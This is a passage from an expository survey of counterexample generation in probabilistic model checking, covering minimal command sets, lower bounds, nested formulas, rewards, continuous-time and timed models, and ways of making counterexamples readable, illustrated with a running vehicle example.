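On the smallest consensus model, the MaxSAT method was at least half a million times faster, although its formulas did little to narrow the search. Four of the ten commands occur on every path, which leaves 63 possible sets of up to nine commands, and the method tested more than half of them. It was still fast because each test takes very little time on a model with 272 states. On the shared-channel and FireWire models, by contrast, the formulas excluded almost all sets, and finding these formulas took more than 80 percent of the running time.

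For the largest wireless model, the integer program returned 38 commands, but a model checker showed that these did not violate the bound. Dehnert and colleagues blame rounding in the solver, which is plausible because the bound was only 0.0000001. The MaxSAT method avoids this kind of error by running a model checker on every candidate.

Published minimal sizes don't always agree. For a FireWire model with 1,743 states and a bound of 0.5, Wimmer and colleagues report a minimum of 28 commands, while Dehnert and colleagues report 24. The transition counts in the two papers differ by two, so the models may not be quite identical.

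The sizes of the command sets are less impressive than the speed of finding them. In the smaller shared-channel model, the minimal set contains 36 of the 38 relevant commands, so the engineer can rule out only two. FireWire has the best reduction in the table, but the property tested there is that a leader is elected, which is what the protocol is meant to do.

### Removing branches and values

A command in a minimal set can still contain superfluous parts. With a separate label for each branch, the integer program can also find the fewest branches that break the bound. For the vehicle and the bound of 0.18, the minimal command set consists of the commands for start and ice. Three of their six branches are enough:

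```
[] place=0 -> 0.5:(place'=1);
[] place=1 -> 0.5:(place'=1) + 0.2:(place'=3);
```

As in a critical subsystem, the missing probability leads to a safe state. These branches generate exactly the smallest critical subsystem from before.

Labels can also represent variable values. Wimmer and colleagues label each branch of a transition with the variables' values in its successor state, and then minimize the number of values. The vehicle's variable needs only 0, 1 and 3. If the result has to be an interval, extra constraints prevent gaps, and the smallest range is 0 to 3. This range includes the ramp only because the programmer arbitrarily numbered it 2.

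Wimmer and colleagues recommend selecting commands first, then branches, then values, because each step leaves a smaller problem for the next. On the wireless model with 28,598 states, this reduced 42 relevant commands to 33, their 72 branches to 49, and 101 variable values to 67. On the smaller shared-channel model, the first step removed only two of the 38 commands, but the second reduced 90 branches to 70. The solver ran out of time in some of these steps, so smaller selections may exist.

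### Correct commands in a minimal set

In the coin program, the minimal set for a bound of 0.5 contains c1, c3 and c4, but only c3 is faulty. c1 is a fair coin flip, and c4 just records that processing has taken place. Both are in the set because the program can't reach the bad state without them. A minimal set doesn't rank its commands, and it may include many correct ones that are needed to set up a fault.

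Wimmer and colleagues write that, as with critical subsystems, a repair has to change at least one command in the set. This holds only if the engineer edits existing commands, because adding a new module can also repair the program. For example, a supervisor module that also has the action `proc` can block processing whenever its own guard is false.

The commands missing from a set can also be informative. Wimmer and colleagues planted a bug in the consensus protocol, in which processes flip coins to decide whether to raise or lower a shared counter. They made the coin flip lower the counter with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. For a bound of 0.5, the minimal set did not include the command that raises the counter. They take this as a hint that the coin flip is at fault, since the protocol can violate the bound without the counter going up.

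This example is weaker evidence than it seems. The protocol with a fair coin reaches the same outcome with probability 0.5556, so it also violates the bound of 0.5. The missing command is evidence of the bias only if the minimal set for the fair coin includes that command. To infer the bias, an engineer also has to know that the counter should move in both directions.

### Tool support

According to Ábrahám and colleagues, the only public tools for probabilistic counterexamples in 2014 were DiPro and COMICS, which both worked with paths and states. Adding support to the mainstream model checkers was still an open task. Storm can now generate command-level counterexamples. Hensel and colleagues report that it accepts programs in PRISM's language and in JANI, another modelling language, and has a Python interface for building prototypes. *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program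 Sketches* (Češka, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) describes one such prototype, built on Storm and the solver Z3, that uses command-level counterexamples to discard many faulty designs at once.

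## Lower bounds, nested formulas, rewards and continuous time

Path sets, critical subsystems and command sets all prove that the probability of reaching a bad state is too high. Engineers also write other kinds of requirements, such as "the vehicle arrives with probability at least 0.65" or "the trip takes at most two minutes on average", and some of these need a different kind of evidence.

### Lower bounds

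The original vehicle just meets the requirement of 0.65, because it crashes with probability 0.35 and otherwise arrives. Now suppose that it reaches the done state from the ice with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3, and with probability 0.1 gets lost on a ring road, modeled as two states that alternate forever. It then arrives with probability 0.55, crashes with probability 0.35 and circles forever with probability 0.10.

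Evidence against the requirement has to consist of failures to arrive. Arriving with probability at least 0.65 means failing to arrive with probability at most 0.35, which is an upper bound. A list of arrivals can't refute the requirement because, as *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* points out, there is always a set of successful paths with too little probability, namely the empty set. A subsystem with a low probability of arrival can't refute it either, since removing part of a chain cannot raise that probability.

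But a vehicle on the ring road never reaches a state called "failed". Han and colleagues solve this with bottom strongly connected components. Such a component is a group of states that can all reach one another and that the chain can't leave. If it contains no target state, a run has failed as soon as it enters. For a general "until" formula, the reduction reads

P≥p (Φ U Ψ) ≡ P≤1−p (Φ* U (Ψ* ∨ b)),

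where Φ* means "Φ but not Ψ", Ψ* means "neither Φ nor Ψ", and b marks the bottom components in which every state satisfies Φ*. Before looking for these components, the program turns all Ψ-states and Ψ*-states into dead ends, because the outcome is already settled there.

In the example, b marks the crash state and both states of the ring road. The likeliest failures are:

| Path | Probability | Total so far |
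|---|---|---|
| start, ramp, crash | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| start, ice, crash | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| start, ice, ice, crash | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| start, ice, ring road | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| start, ice (3 times), crash | 0.025 | 0.375 |

Five paths refute the requirement. All crashes together have a probability of exactly 0.35, which doesn't exceed the limit, so every counterexample includes at least one path onto the ring road.

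In an MDP, the scheduler can create such a component through its choices. A driver who always picks "wait" in the start state never arrives, which refutes every lower bound above 0. The path in that counterexample contains only the start state.

### Step limits and bounds of 0 and 1

With a step limit, a run can also fail by being late. Suppose the original vehicle must arrive within two steps with probability at least 0.7. Han and colleagues again limit the probability of failure, here to 0.3, but every evidence now has exactly as many steps as the limit allows. A breadth-first search finds the states the vehicle can be in after that many steps without having arrived. After two steps, the vehicle is still on the ice with probability 0.25, has crashed on the ramp with probability 0.15, or has crashed on the ice with probability 0.10. The first two paths together exceed the limit, with a total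 probability of 0.40. The strongest evidence is the path start, ice, ice, although 60 percent of the vehicles that take it arrive later.

If the bound is 0 or 1 and there is no step limit, the sizes of the transition probabilities don't matter. Only the graph does:

| Requirement on reaching a target | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| probability 0 | one path to the target |
| probability 1 | one path to a state that can't reach the target |
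| probability above 0 | a proof that no path reaches the target |
| probability below 1 | a proof that the chain never loses its access to the target |

Han and colleagues handle these cases using computation tree logic (CTL), the non-probabilistic logic on which PCTL builds. The path from start to ice to ring road refutes "the vehicle arrives with probability 1", even if the path's probability were one in a million.

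The last two rows concern all paths, so no single path can settle them. For "above 0", a suitable proof is a set of states that includes the initial state, contains no target and has no transitions leaving it. For "below 1", the machine from the earlier example, which fails once in a hundred rounds, violates the requirement "the machine ever fails with probability below 1". The proof is that its working state, the only state before the failure, has a transition to the failure.

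### Probabilities inside probabilities

PCTL allows one probability bound inside another. Suppose we call a state dangerous if the vehicle crashes from it with probability at least 0.45, and require that the vehicle enter a dangerous state with probability at most 0.25:

P≤0.25 (F P≥0.45 (F crash)).

The ramp is dangerous because its crash probability is 0.5, but the ice, at 0.4, is not. The path from the start to the ramp has probability 0.3, which breaks the outer bound, but it doesn't show that the ramp is dangerous. A reader can look up an ordinary label such as "crash" in the model but has to calculate whether a state is "dangerous", so that claim needs its own proof. Here the proof is the path from the ramp to the crash state, which has probability 0.5.

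Attaching the second path to the end of the first gives a small tree in which each level is checked against a different bound. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.15, which violates neither bound. If the inner formula is on the left of an "until", every state along the path needs an annotation of this kind.

An inner upper bound needs a different annotation. To show that the crash probability from the ice is at most 0.45, we can list arrivals whose probabilities add up to at least 0.55. The four shortest are enough, since 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.0375 = 0.5625.

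Annotated paths are not always enough as counterexamples for MDPs. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) show that none of three previously proposed forms of counterexample (sets of paths, tree-shaped MDPs, and Markov chains) covers all the safety properties that PCTL can express. Finite path sets and trees fail even for some strict upper bounds, such as "less than 0.35" for the original vehicle.

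A combination of two requirements shows why a Markov chain may not be enough. Suppose a switch has two actions. "Left" causes a fire with probability 0.6, "right" causes a flood with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing happens. The requirement is

P≤0.5 (F fire) ∨ P≤0.5 (F flood).

PCTL evaluates each half separately over all schedulers, so "left" refutes the first half and "right" refutes the second. Under any single scheduler, however, the two accidents have a combined probability of at most 0.6, so at least one accident stays within its limit. Every induced chain therefore satisfies the requirement, although the MDP violates it. The counterexample has to keep both actions, so it must be an MDP.

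Chadha and Viswanathan therefore accept as a counterexample any MDP that violates the property and that the original model simulates. This means that each state of the smaller model has a counterpart in the original with the same labels, and for each action of the state, the counterpart has an action that gives at least as much probability to the corresponding successors. The counterexample also includes the list of counterparts, because their refinement method uses it.

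Finding the smallest counterexample of this kind is NP-complete, and Chadha and Viswanathan think even a good approximation is unlikely to be feasible. However, a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds a counterexample from which no state or transition can be removed. Chadha and Viswanathan also identify a more restricted logic, called weak safety, for which trees do suffice as counterexamples.

In *PCTL Model Checking of Markov Chains*, Fecher, Huth and colleagues take a different approach to nested formulas. They treat the truth or falsity of a formula as a winning strategy in a game. The strategy can serve as evidence for either verdict, and it follows the formula through its nested levels.

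### Properties of infinite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes whole runs and has no probability bounds inside its formulas. It can express the order of events or what happens infinitely often. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples* describes the standard way of reducing an upper bound on such a property to reachability:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads a run state by state and accepts or rejects it according to which of the machine's own states recur forever.
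2. Run the model and the automaton side by side. A state of this product is a pair of a model state and an automaton state.
3. Find the end components in which a scheduler can make the automaton accept with probability 1.
4. Compute the maximum probability of reaching one of them.

The automaton must be deterministic so that each path of the model corresponds to exactly one path of the product, with the same probability. All the earlier forms of evidence then apply to the product.

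For the property "the vehicle waits on the ice at least once and then crashes", the product has two copies of the ice state, one before the first wait and one after it. Only crashes from the second copy count, and their probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. A critical subsystem of the product may keep one copy and drop the other, so the engineer can see from it when the ice matters.

Counterexamples to properties of infinite behaviour need more than a path. Suppose a new server becomes stable with probability 0.7 and enters a faulty mode with probability 0.3, where it alternates between running and rebooting forever. The requirement is that the server reboots infinitely often with probability at most 0.2. The single path from "new" to "running" has probability 0.3, which is enough to refute the requirement, but it contains no reboot, so the reader also has to know that the server can't leave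 the faulty mode and keeps rebooting there.

Schmalz, Varacca and Völzer (2009), in *Counterexamples in Probabilistic LTL Model Checking*, put both facts into the counterexample. If the specification must hold with probability 1, their counterexample is a pair (x, c) of finite words such that every run that begins with x and contains c infinitely often violates the specification. For the specification "the server eventually stops rebooting", x is "new, running" and c is "reboot". The pair proves a violation with positive probability because the server, once in the faulty mode, reboots infinitely often with probability 1. For other bounds, they replace x and c with sets of words. They also propose an interactive game with the model checker to help the user find the error.

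### Reaching a state within a budget

Models can also attach a cost or reward, such as time, energy or money, to each transition. A requirement may then limit the probability of reaching a bad state with a total cost of at most B. Step limits are the special case in which every transition has cost 1.

With unequal costs, even the strongest evidence becomes hard to find. Consider two forks in a row, after which the system fails, and a budget of 6:

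| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First fork | probability 0.6, cost 5 | probability 0.4, cost 1 |
| Second fork | probability 0.7, cost 4 | probability 0.3, cost 1 |

The most likely path goes left twice, but its cost of 9 exceeds the budget. The most likely path within the budget is "right, left", with probability 0.28 and cost 5. Dijkstra's algorithm would miss it because it keeps only the most likely way past the first fork, which is left. From there, the only path within the budget is "left, right", with probability 0.18.

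When a model has many forks, the task is to choose where to take a likelier branch that accumulates more reward, while keeping the total within the bound. This is a form of the knapsack problem. Han and colleagues identify the general task as the constrained shortest path problem, which is NP-complete. Finding a smallest counterexample requires the k best paths under the same constraint.

When costs are whole numbers and the budget is modest, it is practical to keep a table of the most probable path to each state for each amount spent so far, much as the Bellman-Ford method does for each number of steps. Han and colleagues report such pseudo-polynomial algorithms for one or two resources and describe the remaining cases as strongly NP-complete, which would rule out algorithms of this kind. That description can apply only if the number of resources is not fixed in advance. With three resources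 the table still works, though its size is multiplied by the third budget.

Braitling, Wimmer and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Bounded Model Checking*, extend the SMT-based search for failure paths to such budgets.

### Expected rewards

A requirement can also limit the average cost of a run. Suppose each step of the vehicle takes one minute, and the trip may last at most 1.9 minutes on average, whether it ends in a crash or an arrival. The expected time r(s) from a state is 0 at the end of the trip and otherwise

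r(s) = rew(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · r(s′),

where rew(s) is the cost of leaving s. For the original vehicle, r(ice) = 2, r(ramp) = 1 and r(start) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3, so the vehicle violates the limit.

Suppose we drop the ramp to find which part of the model breaks the limit. Three in ten trips then leave the subsystem, and we have to decide how much time to count for them. By the usual convention, the expected reward is infinite if a run can miss the target with positive probability. Treating the lost trips as failures, as for reachability, would therefore make this subsystem exceed every limit, including limits that the full model meets. *Counterexamples for Expected Rewards* (Quatmann, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) instead treats leaving the subsystem as reaching the target. The lost trips then add no further time, and the subsystem's expected time can't exceed that of the full model.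 Start and ice alone give 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 minutes, which is enough to break the limit of 1.9.

This argument holds only if rewards are never negative. Suppose the numbers stand for energy, and the ramp leads downhill and recharges the battery by one unit. The full model then uses 1 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.7 units and stays within the limit. The subsystem without the ramp uses 2.0, so we would wrongly conclude that the full model violates the requirement.

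Quatmann and colleagues offer a second definition, the critical reward subsystem, which keeps every state and transition but sets the reward to zero outside a selected set of states. This works well if high-reward states lie far apart, because the selection needn't include the low-reward states between them. If only one state has a positive reward, however, the engineer learns nothing new from the selection.

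For both definitions they adapt the integer program for critical subsystems. In the first, each state's variable may be at most its expected reward in the full model if the solver keeps the state, and 0 otherwise. They also adapt path search and best-first search. In the tests, the limit was half the true expected reward, and each run had one hour and 6 GB of memory. "Self-stabilization" is a protocol that brings a ring of processes into a stable configuration:

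| Model | States | Integer program | Path search | Best-first search | States with reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds 10-6 | 352,535 | 972 (not proved minimal) | 2,447 | 3,780 | 229 of 87,360 |
| Crowds 20-6 | 10.6 million | out of memory | over 1 h | 23,386 | out of memory |
| Self-stabilization, 15 | 32,768 | 360 (not proved minimal) | 362 | 381 | 167 of 32,768 |
| Contract 5-2 | 33,790 | 2,353 | 2,481 | 2,848 | 574 of 1,163 |

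On Crowds 10-6, the integer program found a subsystem of 1,293 states after 36 seconds, about half the size of the one from path search. The program is therefore useful even if it is stopped before it proves minimality. The last column shows that a few hundred states account for half the expected time in Crowds, while in contract signing it takes about half of all the states with a reward.

If a run can miss the target, no subsystem is needed. The lost vehicle's expected travel time is infinite, and the path from start through ice to the ring road is enough to prove it.

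The probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, so a lower bound on one is an upper bound on the other. Expected rewards have no complement, so their lower bounds can't be converted this way. To refute "the trip takes at least three minutes on average", we must show that the average for the whole model is below three minutes, and no part of the model can prove that. A certificate can, because it gives an upper bound on the expected time from every state.

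### Deadlines in continuous time

In a continuous-time Markov chain, the system stays in each state s for a random time, and the probability that it leaves within time t is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the rate of s. Any run with exact times has probability zero, so an evidence is an untimed path that stands for all the ways of timing it. The probability of completing the path within a deadline is the product of its jump probabilities, multiplied by the probability that its waiting times total at most the deadline.

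Let the vehicle leave the start state at rate 1 per minute, the ice at rate 0.5 and the ramp at rate 2. The ice no longer needs a loop, because waiting is now part of the state, so the vehicle goes from the ice to a crash with probability 0.4 and to done with probability 0.6. For a path through two states with different rates a and b, the probability of being on time is

1 − (b·e^(−at) − a·e^(−bt)) / (b − a).

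With a deadline of two minutes, this gives:

| Crash path | Jump probability | On time | Crash by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, ice, crash | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| start, ramp, crash | 0.15 | 0.748 | 0.112 |

Together, the two paths have a probability of 0.192, which exceeds a bound of 0.18. The ice path is more likely without the deadline, but the ramp path is more likely within two minutes because the vehicle leaves the ice slowly. A shortest-path algorithm can't find this order directly, since the "on time" factor doesn't split into one factor per step. But a path's jump probability is always an upper limit on its timed value, so a program can list paths in decreasing order of jump probability and compute the timed value of each. Once the next jump probability is no higher than the best timed value so far, the path with that value is the strongest evidence.

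Model checkers compute the total probability by uniformization. They choose a rate at least as high as every rate in the model, here 2, and let all states act at that rate. A slower state then often does nothing, so start gets a loop with probability 0.5 and the ice gets one with probability 0.75. The number of steps within two minutes follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2 × 2 = 4, and

Pr(crash within t) = Σ Pr(n steps by time t) · Pr(crash within n steps),

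summed over all n. A deadline thus becomes a weighted mixture of step limits.

Han and Katoen extended path sets to deadline properties in 2007, and Han and colleagues say this work builds on their discrete-time algorithms. Enumerating the paths of the uniformized chain has a drawback because the new loops turn each of the vehicle's two crash paths into infinitely many paths that differ only in how often the vehicle does nothing.

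Critical subsystems carry over too, provided each state keeps its full rate and the transitions left out of the subsystem are redirected to a safe state. If we deleted the transitions from start to ramp and done without redirecting them, the vehicle would stay in start longer.

### Clocks and choices: timed automata

Probabilistic timed automata combine real time with choices. They have locations and clocks that all run at the same speed. An invariant limits how long the system may stay in a location, and a guard limits when it may take a transition. Suppose a driver must stay on the ice for at least one minute and may stay for up to ten. Leaving within the first two minutes leads to a crash with probability 0.4, and leaving later with probability 0.1. Since a clock can show any real number, the model has infinitely many states, so nobody can list the states of a subsystem.

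*Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (Jantsch, Funke and Baier, 2020) therefore lets a subsystem tighten invariants and guards as well as drop locations and transitions. To prove that some driver crashes with probability at least 0.2, it is enough to keep the start and the ice and to cut the time allowed on the ice from ten minutes to one. The tightened invariant records the scheduler's choice to have the driver leave as soon as the rules allow, which gives a crash probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

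The same cut would be wrong in a claim about every driver. A patient driver waits for more than two minutes and crashes with probability 0.05, but the shortened invariant removes that option and raises the minimum crash probability to 0.20. For minimum probabilities, Jantsch and colleagues therefore require strong subsystems, which keep every action and all the waiting time that the original invariant allows. This extends to timed systems the rule that a witness for a minimum probability must not delete actions.

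A deadline K for the whole run needs only one more clock. The system never resets it, and every invariant also requires it to be at most K.

To compute witnesses, Jantsch and colleagues group clock values that allow the same future behaviour, which produces a finite MDP. They find a Farkas certificate for this MDP, take the groups with positive entries, and give each location the tightest invariant that covers its groups. They define three ways of being minimal:

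- The fewest locations. The integer program for this has only one yes/no variable per location, although the finite MDP can be exponentially larger than the automaton.
- The tightest invariants. Many witnesses may be minimal in this sense, since one can be tighter in one location and looser in another.
- The smallest total volume, which measures the clock values that the invariants allow.

The methods of Jantsch and colleagues take exponential time for all three. This is partly unavoidable, because even deciding whether some scheduler reaches the goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-hard. Comparing two given subsystems by their number of locations or the tightness of their invariants is easy, but deciding which has the smaller volume is PP-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

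## Making counterexamples readable

An engineer reads a counterexample to find out what to change. The algorithms described so far minimize the number of paths, states or commands, on the assumption that a smaller counterexample is clearer. The vehicle example gives reason to doubt this, because its smallest path set contains one path from each hazard and so doesn't show that the ice alone breaks the bound.

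### When the likeliest paths point the wrong way

In *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum give an example in which the most likely paths are misleading. A system goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. At each step after that, it either fails or waits, and the probability of failing is 0.5 on the left and 0.01 on the right. It eventually fails on either side, and the bound on the probability of failure is 0.5.

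| Rank | Path | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, fails at the first step | 0.2 |
| 2 | left, fails at the second step | 0.1 |
| 3 to 6 | left, fails at the third to sixth step | 0.05 down to 0.00625 |
| 7 | right, fails at the first step | 0.006 |
| 8 | right, fails at the second step | 0.0059 |

The first six paths in the list all go left and differ only in how long the system waits. The smallest counterexample has 26 paths, these six and the 20 most likely on the right. Only the right side can exceed the bound by itself, because the system goes right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. If an engineer starts at the top of the list and makes the left side perfectly safe, the system still fails with probability 0.6.

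Andrés and colleagues therefore divide a counterexample into groups of paths, which they call witnesses, and list five properties that the groups should have:

- Similarity: the paths in a witness provide similar debugging information.
- Originality: different witnesses provide different information.
- Accuracy: more probable witnesses show behaviour that is more likely to contain errors.
- Significance: the probability of a witness is close to the bound.
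- Finiteness: there are finitely many witnesses.

A program can check the last two, but similarity and originality depend on what the reader already knows. Accuracy is the most doubtful of the five, because the probability of a witness measures how often the system fails in a certain way, and a typing error can just as easily be in a branch that the system rarely takes.

### Grouping paths by their loops

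To form the groups, Andrés and colleagues treat two paths as similar if they differ only inside loops. The method has four steps:

1. Stop the chain at every bad state and at every state that can't reach one.
2. Find the strongly connected components, the largest groups of states that can all reach one another.
3. In each component, keep only the states through which the chain enters. Connect each of them directly to the states outside, with the total probability of leaving the component there.
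4. Search the resulting loop-free chain for its likeliest paths to a bad state.

Andrés and colleagues call a path in the loop-free chain a rail and the set of original paths it stands for a torrent. A rail has the same probability as its torrent, and no original path belongs to two torrents, so the probabilities of different rails can be added. The search is also slightly faster, because without loops Eppstein's algorithm needs time O(m + k) instead of O(m + n log n + k).

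In the vehicle example, the only loop to remove is the one at the ice state. The formal definition covers only components with more than one state, but it extends easily to single-state loops like this one, which also appear in the example with left and right. With the loop removed, the vehicle goes from the ice directly to a crash with probability 0.4 or to done with probability 0.6. That leaves two rails, start–ice–crash with probability 0.20 and start–ramp–crash with probability 0.15. The ice rail now ranks first, and its witness alone exceeds the bound of 0.18.

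A rail may skip states inside a component, so it might not be a path of the original model. Andrés and colleagues therefore show the user the most likely original path in each group. For the ice, this is the path without waiting, which has probability 0.10 and represents a group with probability 0.20.

If most of the model is one large component, the grouping can leave little to inspect. Andrés and colleagues discuss a chain whose only way out of such a component leads to a bad state. For a bound of 0.9, the counterexample is a single witness with probability 1. They argue that this is more informative than a list of paths whose probabilities add up to 0.91, because it suggests that the designer forgot an exit to a safe state, whereas the list could also result from one wrong number somewhere. This argument is convincing when the probability is exactly 1, but if the component also had a safe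 exit, the fault could be anywhere inside it and the witness wouldn't help to find it. They argue from examples like these and report no test with users.

### Regular expressions

Han and colleagues compress path sets with regular expressions. In their notation, r s means "r, then s", r | s means "r or s", and r* means "r any number of times, including none". Each symbol names the next state and carries the probability of the transition into it. The value of an expression then follows from four rules:

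```
one transition     its probability
r s                value(r) · value(s)
r | s              value(r) + value(s)
r*                 1 / (1 − value(r))
```

The last rule adds up all possible numbers of repetitions, since 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) for r below 1. All ice paths of the vehicle together become one expression,

start ice ice* crash,

with the value 0.5 × 1/(1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.20.

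Expressions can also refute strict bounds that no finite set of paths can refute. For the vehicle and the bound "less than 0.35", the only counterexample is the infinite set of all crash paths. The expression "start ramp crash | start ice ice* crash" describes this set with seven symbols, and its value is exactly 0.35.

To compute expressions, Han and colleagues use state elimination, a standard method from automata theory. To remove a state s, the program takes each predecessor u and each successor v of s and adds a transition from u to v with the label

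(label from u to s) (label from s to s)* (label from s to v).

If a transition from u to v already exists, the program joins the two labels with "|". Removing the ice state creates a direct transition from start to crash with the label "ice ice* crash".

The program can stop before eliminating every state. It finds the strongest evidence, eliminates the states along it, and adds up the values of the branches that now lead directly from the start to the target. If the total doesn't exceed the bound, it sets these branches aside and continues with the strongest evidence that remains.

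The program stops as soon as the total exceeds the bound, which guarantees only that the last branch is necessary. Han and colleagues state that stopping there makes the result minimal, meaning that no branch can be left out, but the vehicle example with a bound of 0.18 shows otherwise. The program first finds the ramp branch, with value 0.15, and then the ice branch, with value 0.20. The ramp branch is unnecessary because the ice branch alone exceeds the bound. A final pass that tries to drop each earlier branch would fix this.

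The order of elimination also affects the length of the expression. In one example from Han and colleagues, one order produces 10 symbols and another produces 17 for the same set of paths. Finding the best order is hard because even approximating the length of the shortest expression is computationally difficult. They therefore use heuristics.

### Merging states that behave alike

Leader election shows how much each kind of compression achieves. The witness counts below rely on all successful assignments of identities being equally likely. The expressions cover all paths of the protocol.

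| Processes, identities, bound | Paths | Witnesses | Symbols in expression | Symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0.9 | 2,223 | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 0.5 | about 640,000 | 7 | 68 | 6 |
| 4, 12, 0.5 | 10,369 | 10,165 | 20,740 | 6 |

In the first two rows, most paths differ only in their failed rounds, so removing the loop removes nearly all of them. With twelve identities, the first round almost always succeeds, so the paths differ in which identities the processes picked. Grouping these paths by loops hardly helps, and the expression has to list every assignment.

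The last column uses bisimulation minimization, which merges states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. All failed assignments become one state u, and all successful ones become one state s. The expression is then

start (u next start)* s leader,

regardless of the number of processes or identities. The reader no longer sees who picked which identity, but that is irrelevant to why the protocol elects a leader.

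Han and colleagues also apply the method to a small Crowds model with two good members, one bad member and two sessions. The bad member identifies the sender by observing it twice. Merging reduces the model from 77 states to 34, and the resulting expression follows a simple pattern in which any number of hops between good members leads to the bad member, and this sequence then repeats once. The expression evaluates to 0.274, which matches the model checker's result. The most probable single path has probability 1/9, or about 0.111.

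The loop rule doesn't work under a step limit, because it also counts repetitions that exceed the limit. Within three steps, the vehicle crashes on the ice with probability 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, not 0.20. Han and colleagues give an alternative evaluation that tracks path length, but describe its complexity as very high. Their method also doesn't handle nested probability bounds.

Damman calls the expressions from his case studies short and intelligible, but he knew the protocols well. An engineer new to a model may find such expressions harder to read.

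### Loops that the user can reopen

A regular expression still describes what happens inside a loop, whereas the tool COMICS hides this at first and shows it on request. As Jansen and colleagues describe, the tool replaces each strongly connected component with a single abstract state, whose outgoing transitions carry the total probability of leaving the component at each exit. It replaces inner loops before the loops that contain them. In the end, only direct transitions from the initial state to the final states remain. For the vehicle, these are start to crash with probability 0.35 and start to done with probability 0.65.

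The user can then open an abstract state to see one level of detail. After each step, COMICS computes a critical subsystem of the partly opened model, so the user only has to look further into the parts it contains. Opening the start state of the vehicle shows the ramp and an abstract ice state, from which the vehicle crashes with probability 0.4. The most likely path at this level crosses the ice and has probability 0.20, which is enough to violate the bound. The critical subsystem therefore leaves out the ramp before the user opens the ice state.

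This result is better than what COMICS gets on the fully detailed vehicle, where both of its search methods keep the unnecessary ramp. Once the loop is closed, the search compares the hazards by their total probabilities.

COMICS has a graphical interface with several layouts for large graphs. Users can choose which states to open or leave the choice to heuristics, and they can revise earlier steps. If a graph is too large to display, the tool can run without drawing it. An engineer still has to open a state before making a repair. The transition from ice to crash with probability 0.4 doesn't exist in the original model, so the probabilities to change are the 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 inside the state.

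Jansen and colleagues think an abstract counterexample would probably already give users enough information for models with millions of states. Their experiments compare subsystem sizes and running times, so they don't test this. Testing it would require giving engineers the same faulty model with different kinds of counterexample and measuring how quickly they find the fault.

### Path abstraction over any set of states

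COMICS builds on path abstraction, which Erika Ábrahám and others introduced in 2010. Their procedure followed the loops of the model, and they did not prove that working step by step produces the same probability as a single computation. Hartmanns and Modderman proved this in *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited (extended version)* (2025) and showed that the procedure does not have to follow the loops.

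The user picks any set A of states that contains no target. The program then changes the chain as follows:

- It deletes all transitions between states in A.
- It finds the input states of A, which are those that the chain can enter from outside, plus the initial state if A contains it.
- It connects each input state to each exit outside A, with the total probability of travelling through A and leaving there.
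- It disconnects the other states in A and leaves the rest of the chain as it was.

For the vehicle, let A contain start and ice. These two states don't form a loop, since the vehicle can't return from the ice to the start. The only input state is start, and its new transitions are:

```
start to crash    0.5 · 0.4          = 0.20
start to ramp                          0.30
start to done     0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6    = 0.50
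```

The first line refutes the bound of 0.18 before the program has analysed the ramp. If the program next abstracts over start, ice and ramp together, the transition from start to crash gets the full probability of 0.35. So ordinary model checking is the special case in which A contains all states except the final ones.

The main theorem is called monotonic absorption. If A is a subset of B, abstracting first over A and then over B gives the same chain as abstracting over B directly. A user can therefore try any sequence of sets and still get the exact probability by abstracting over all non-final states at the end.

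The proof shortens each path by keeping only the first state of every uninterrupted stretch inside A. If A contains only the ice, the path start, ice, ice, ice, crash becomes start, ice, crash. The probability of a path in the new chain is the sum of the probabilities of all original paths that shorten to it. If A is a subset of B, shortening a path for A and then for B has the same result as shortening it for B alone, so both methods add up the probabilities of the same original paths. Hartmanns and Modderman define a Markov chain by the probabilities of its paths instead of a table of single steps to make this argument easy to write down.

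Choosing a different set A of states to abstract can make a violation visible earlier. In one example, a chain reaches a bad state with probability 5/9, and the bound is 4/9. None of the intermediate chains produced by following the loops contains a path that breaks the bound on its own. Abstracting over a different set of four states gives a direct transition to the bad state with probability 13/27 (about 0.48), which exceeds the bound. The user can then trace this transition back to the original paths it stands for.

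Path abstraction can increase the number of transitions, although Hartmanns and Modderman write that it never does and count this as an advantage over state elimination. Suppose A has three input states that all lead to a fourth state, which leads to three exits. Abstraction replaces these six transitions with nine, one from each input state to each exit.

### What Isabelle has checked

The proofs from 2025 take up about six dense pages. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) checks them with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and extends the method to expected rewards. The reward of a new transition is the average reward of the original paths it stands for, weighted by their probabilities. If each step of the vehicle takes one minute, closing the ice loop gives the transition from ice to crash a reward of two minutes, the average time the vehicle stays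 on the ice.

A small program that flips a coin and may end up dividing by zero illustrates the method of abstracting over states. Its user will run it only if the probability of dividing by zero is at most 15 percent. The most likely path to the error has probability 12.5 percent, so no single path refutes the bound. Two of the program's states each lead to the other with probability 1/2 and to their own exit with probability 1/2. From either state, the program therefore leaves through that state's own exit with probability 2/3 and through the other state's exit with probability 1/3. After abstracting over these two states, one path to the error has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 16.7 percent, which refutes the bound. The total probability of reaching the error is 4/9.

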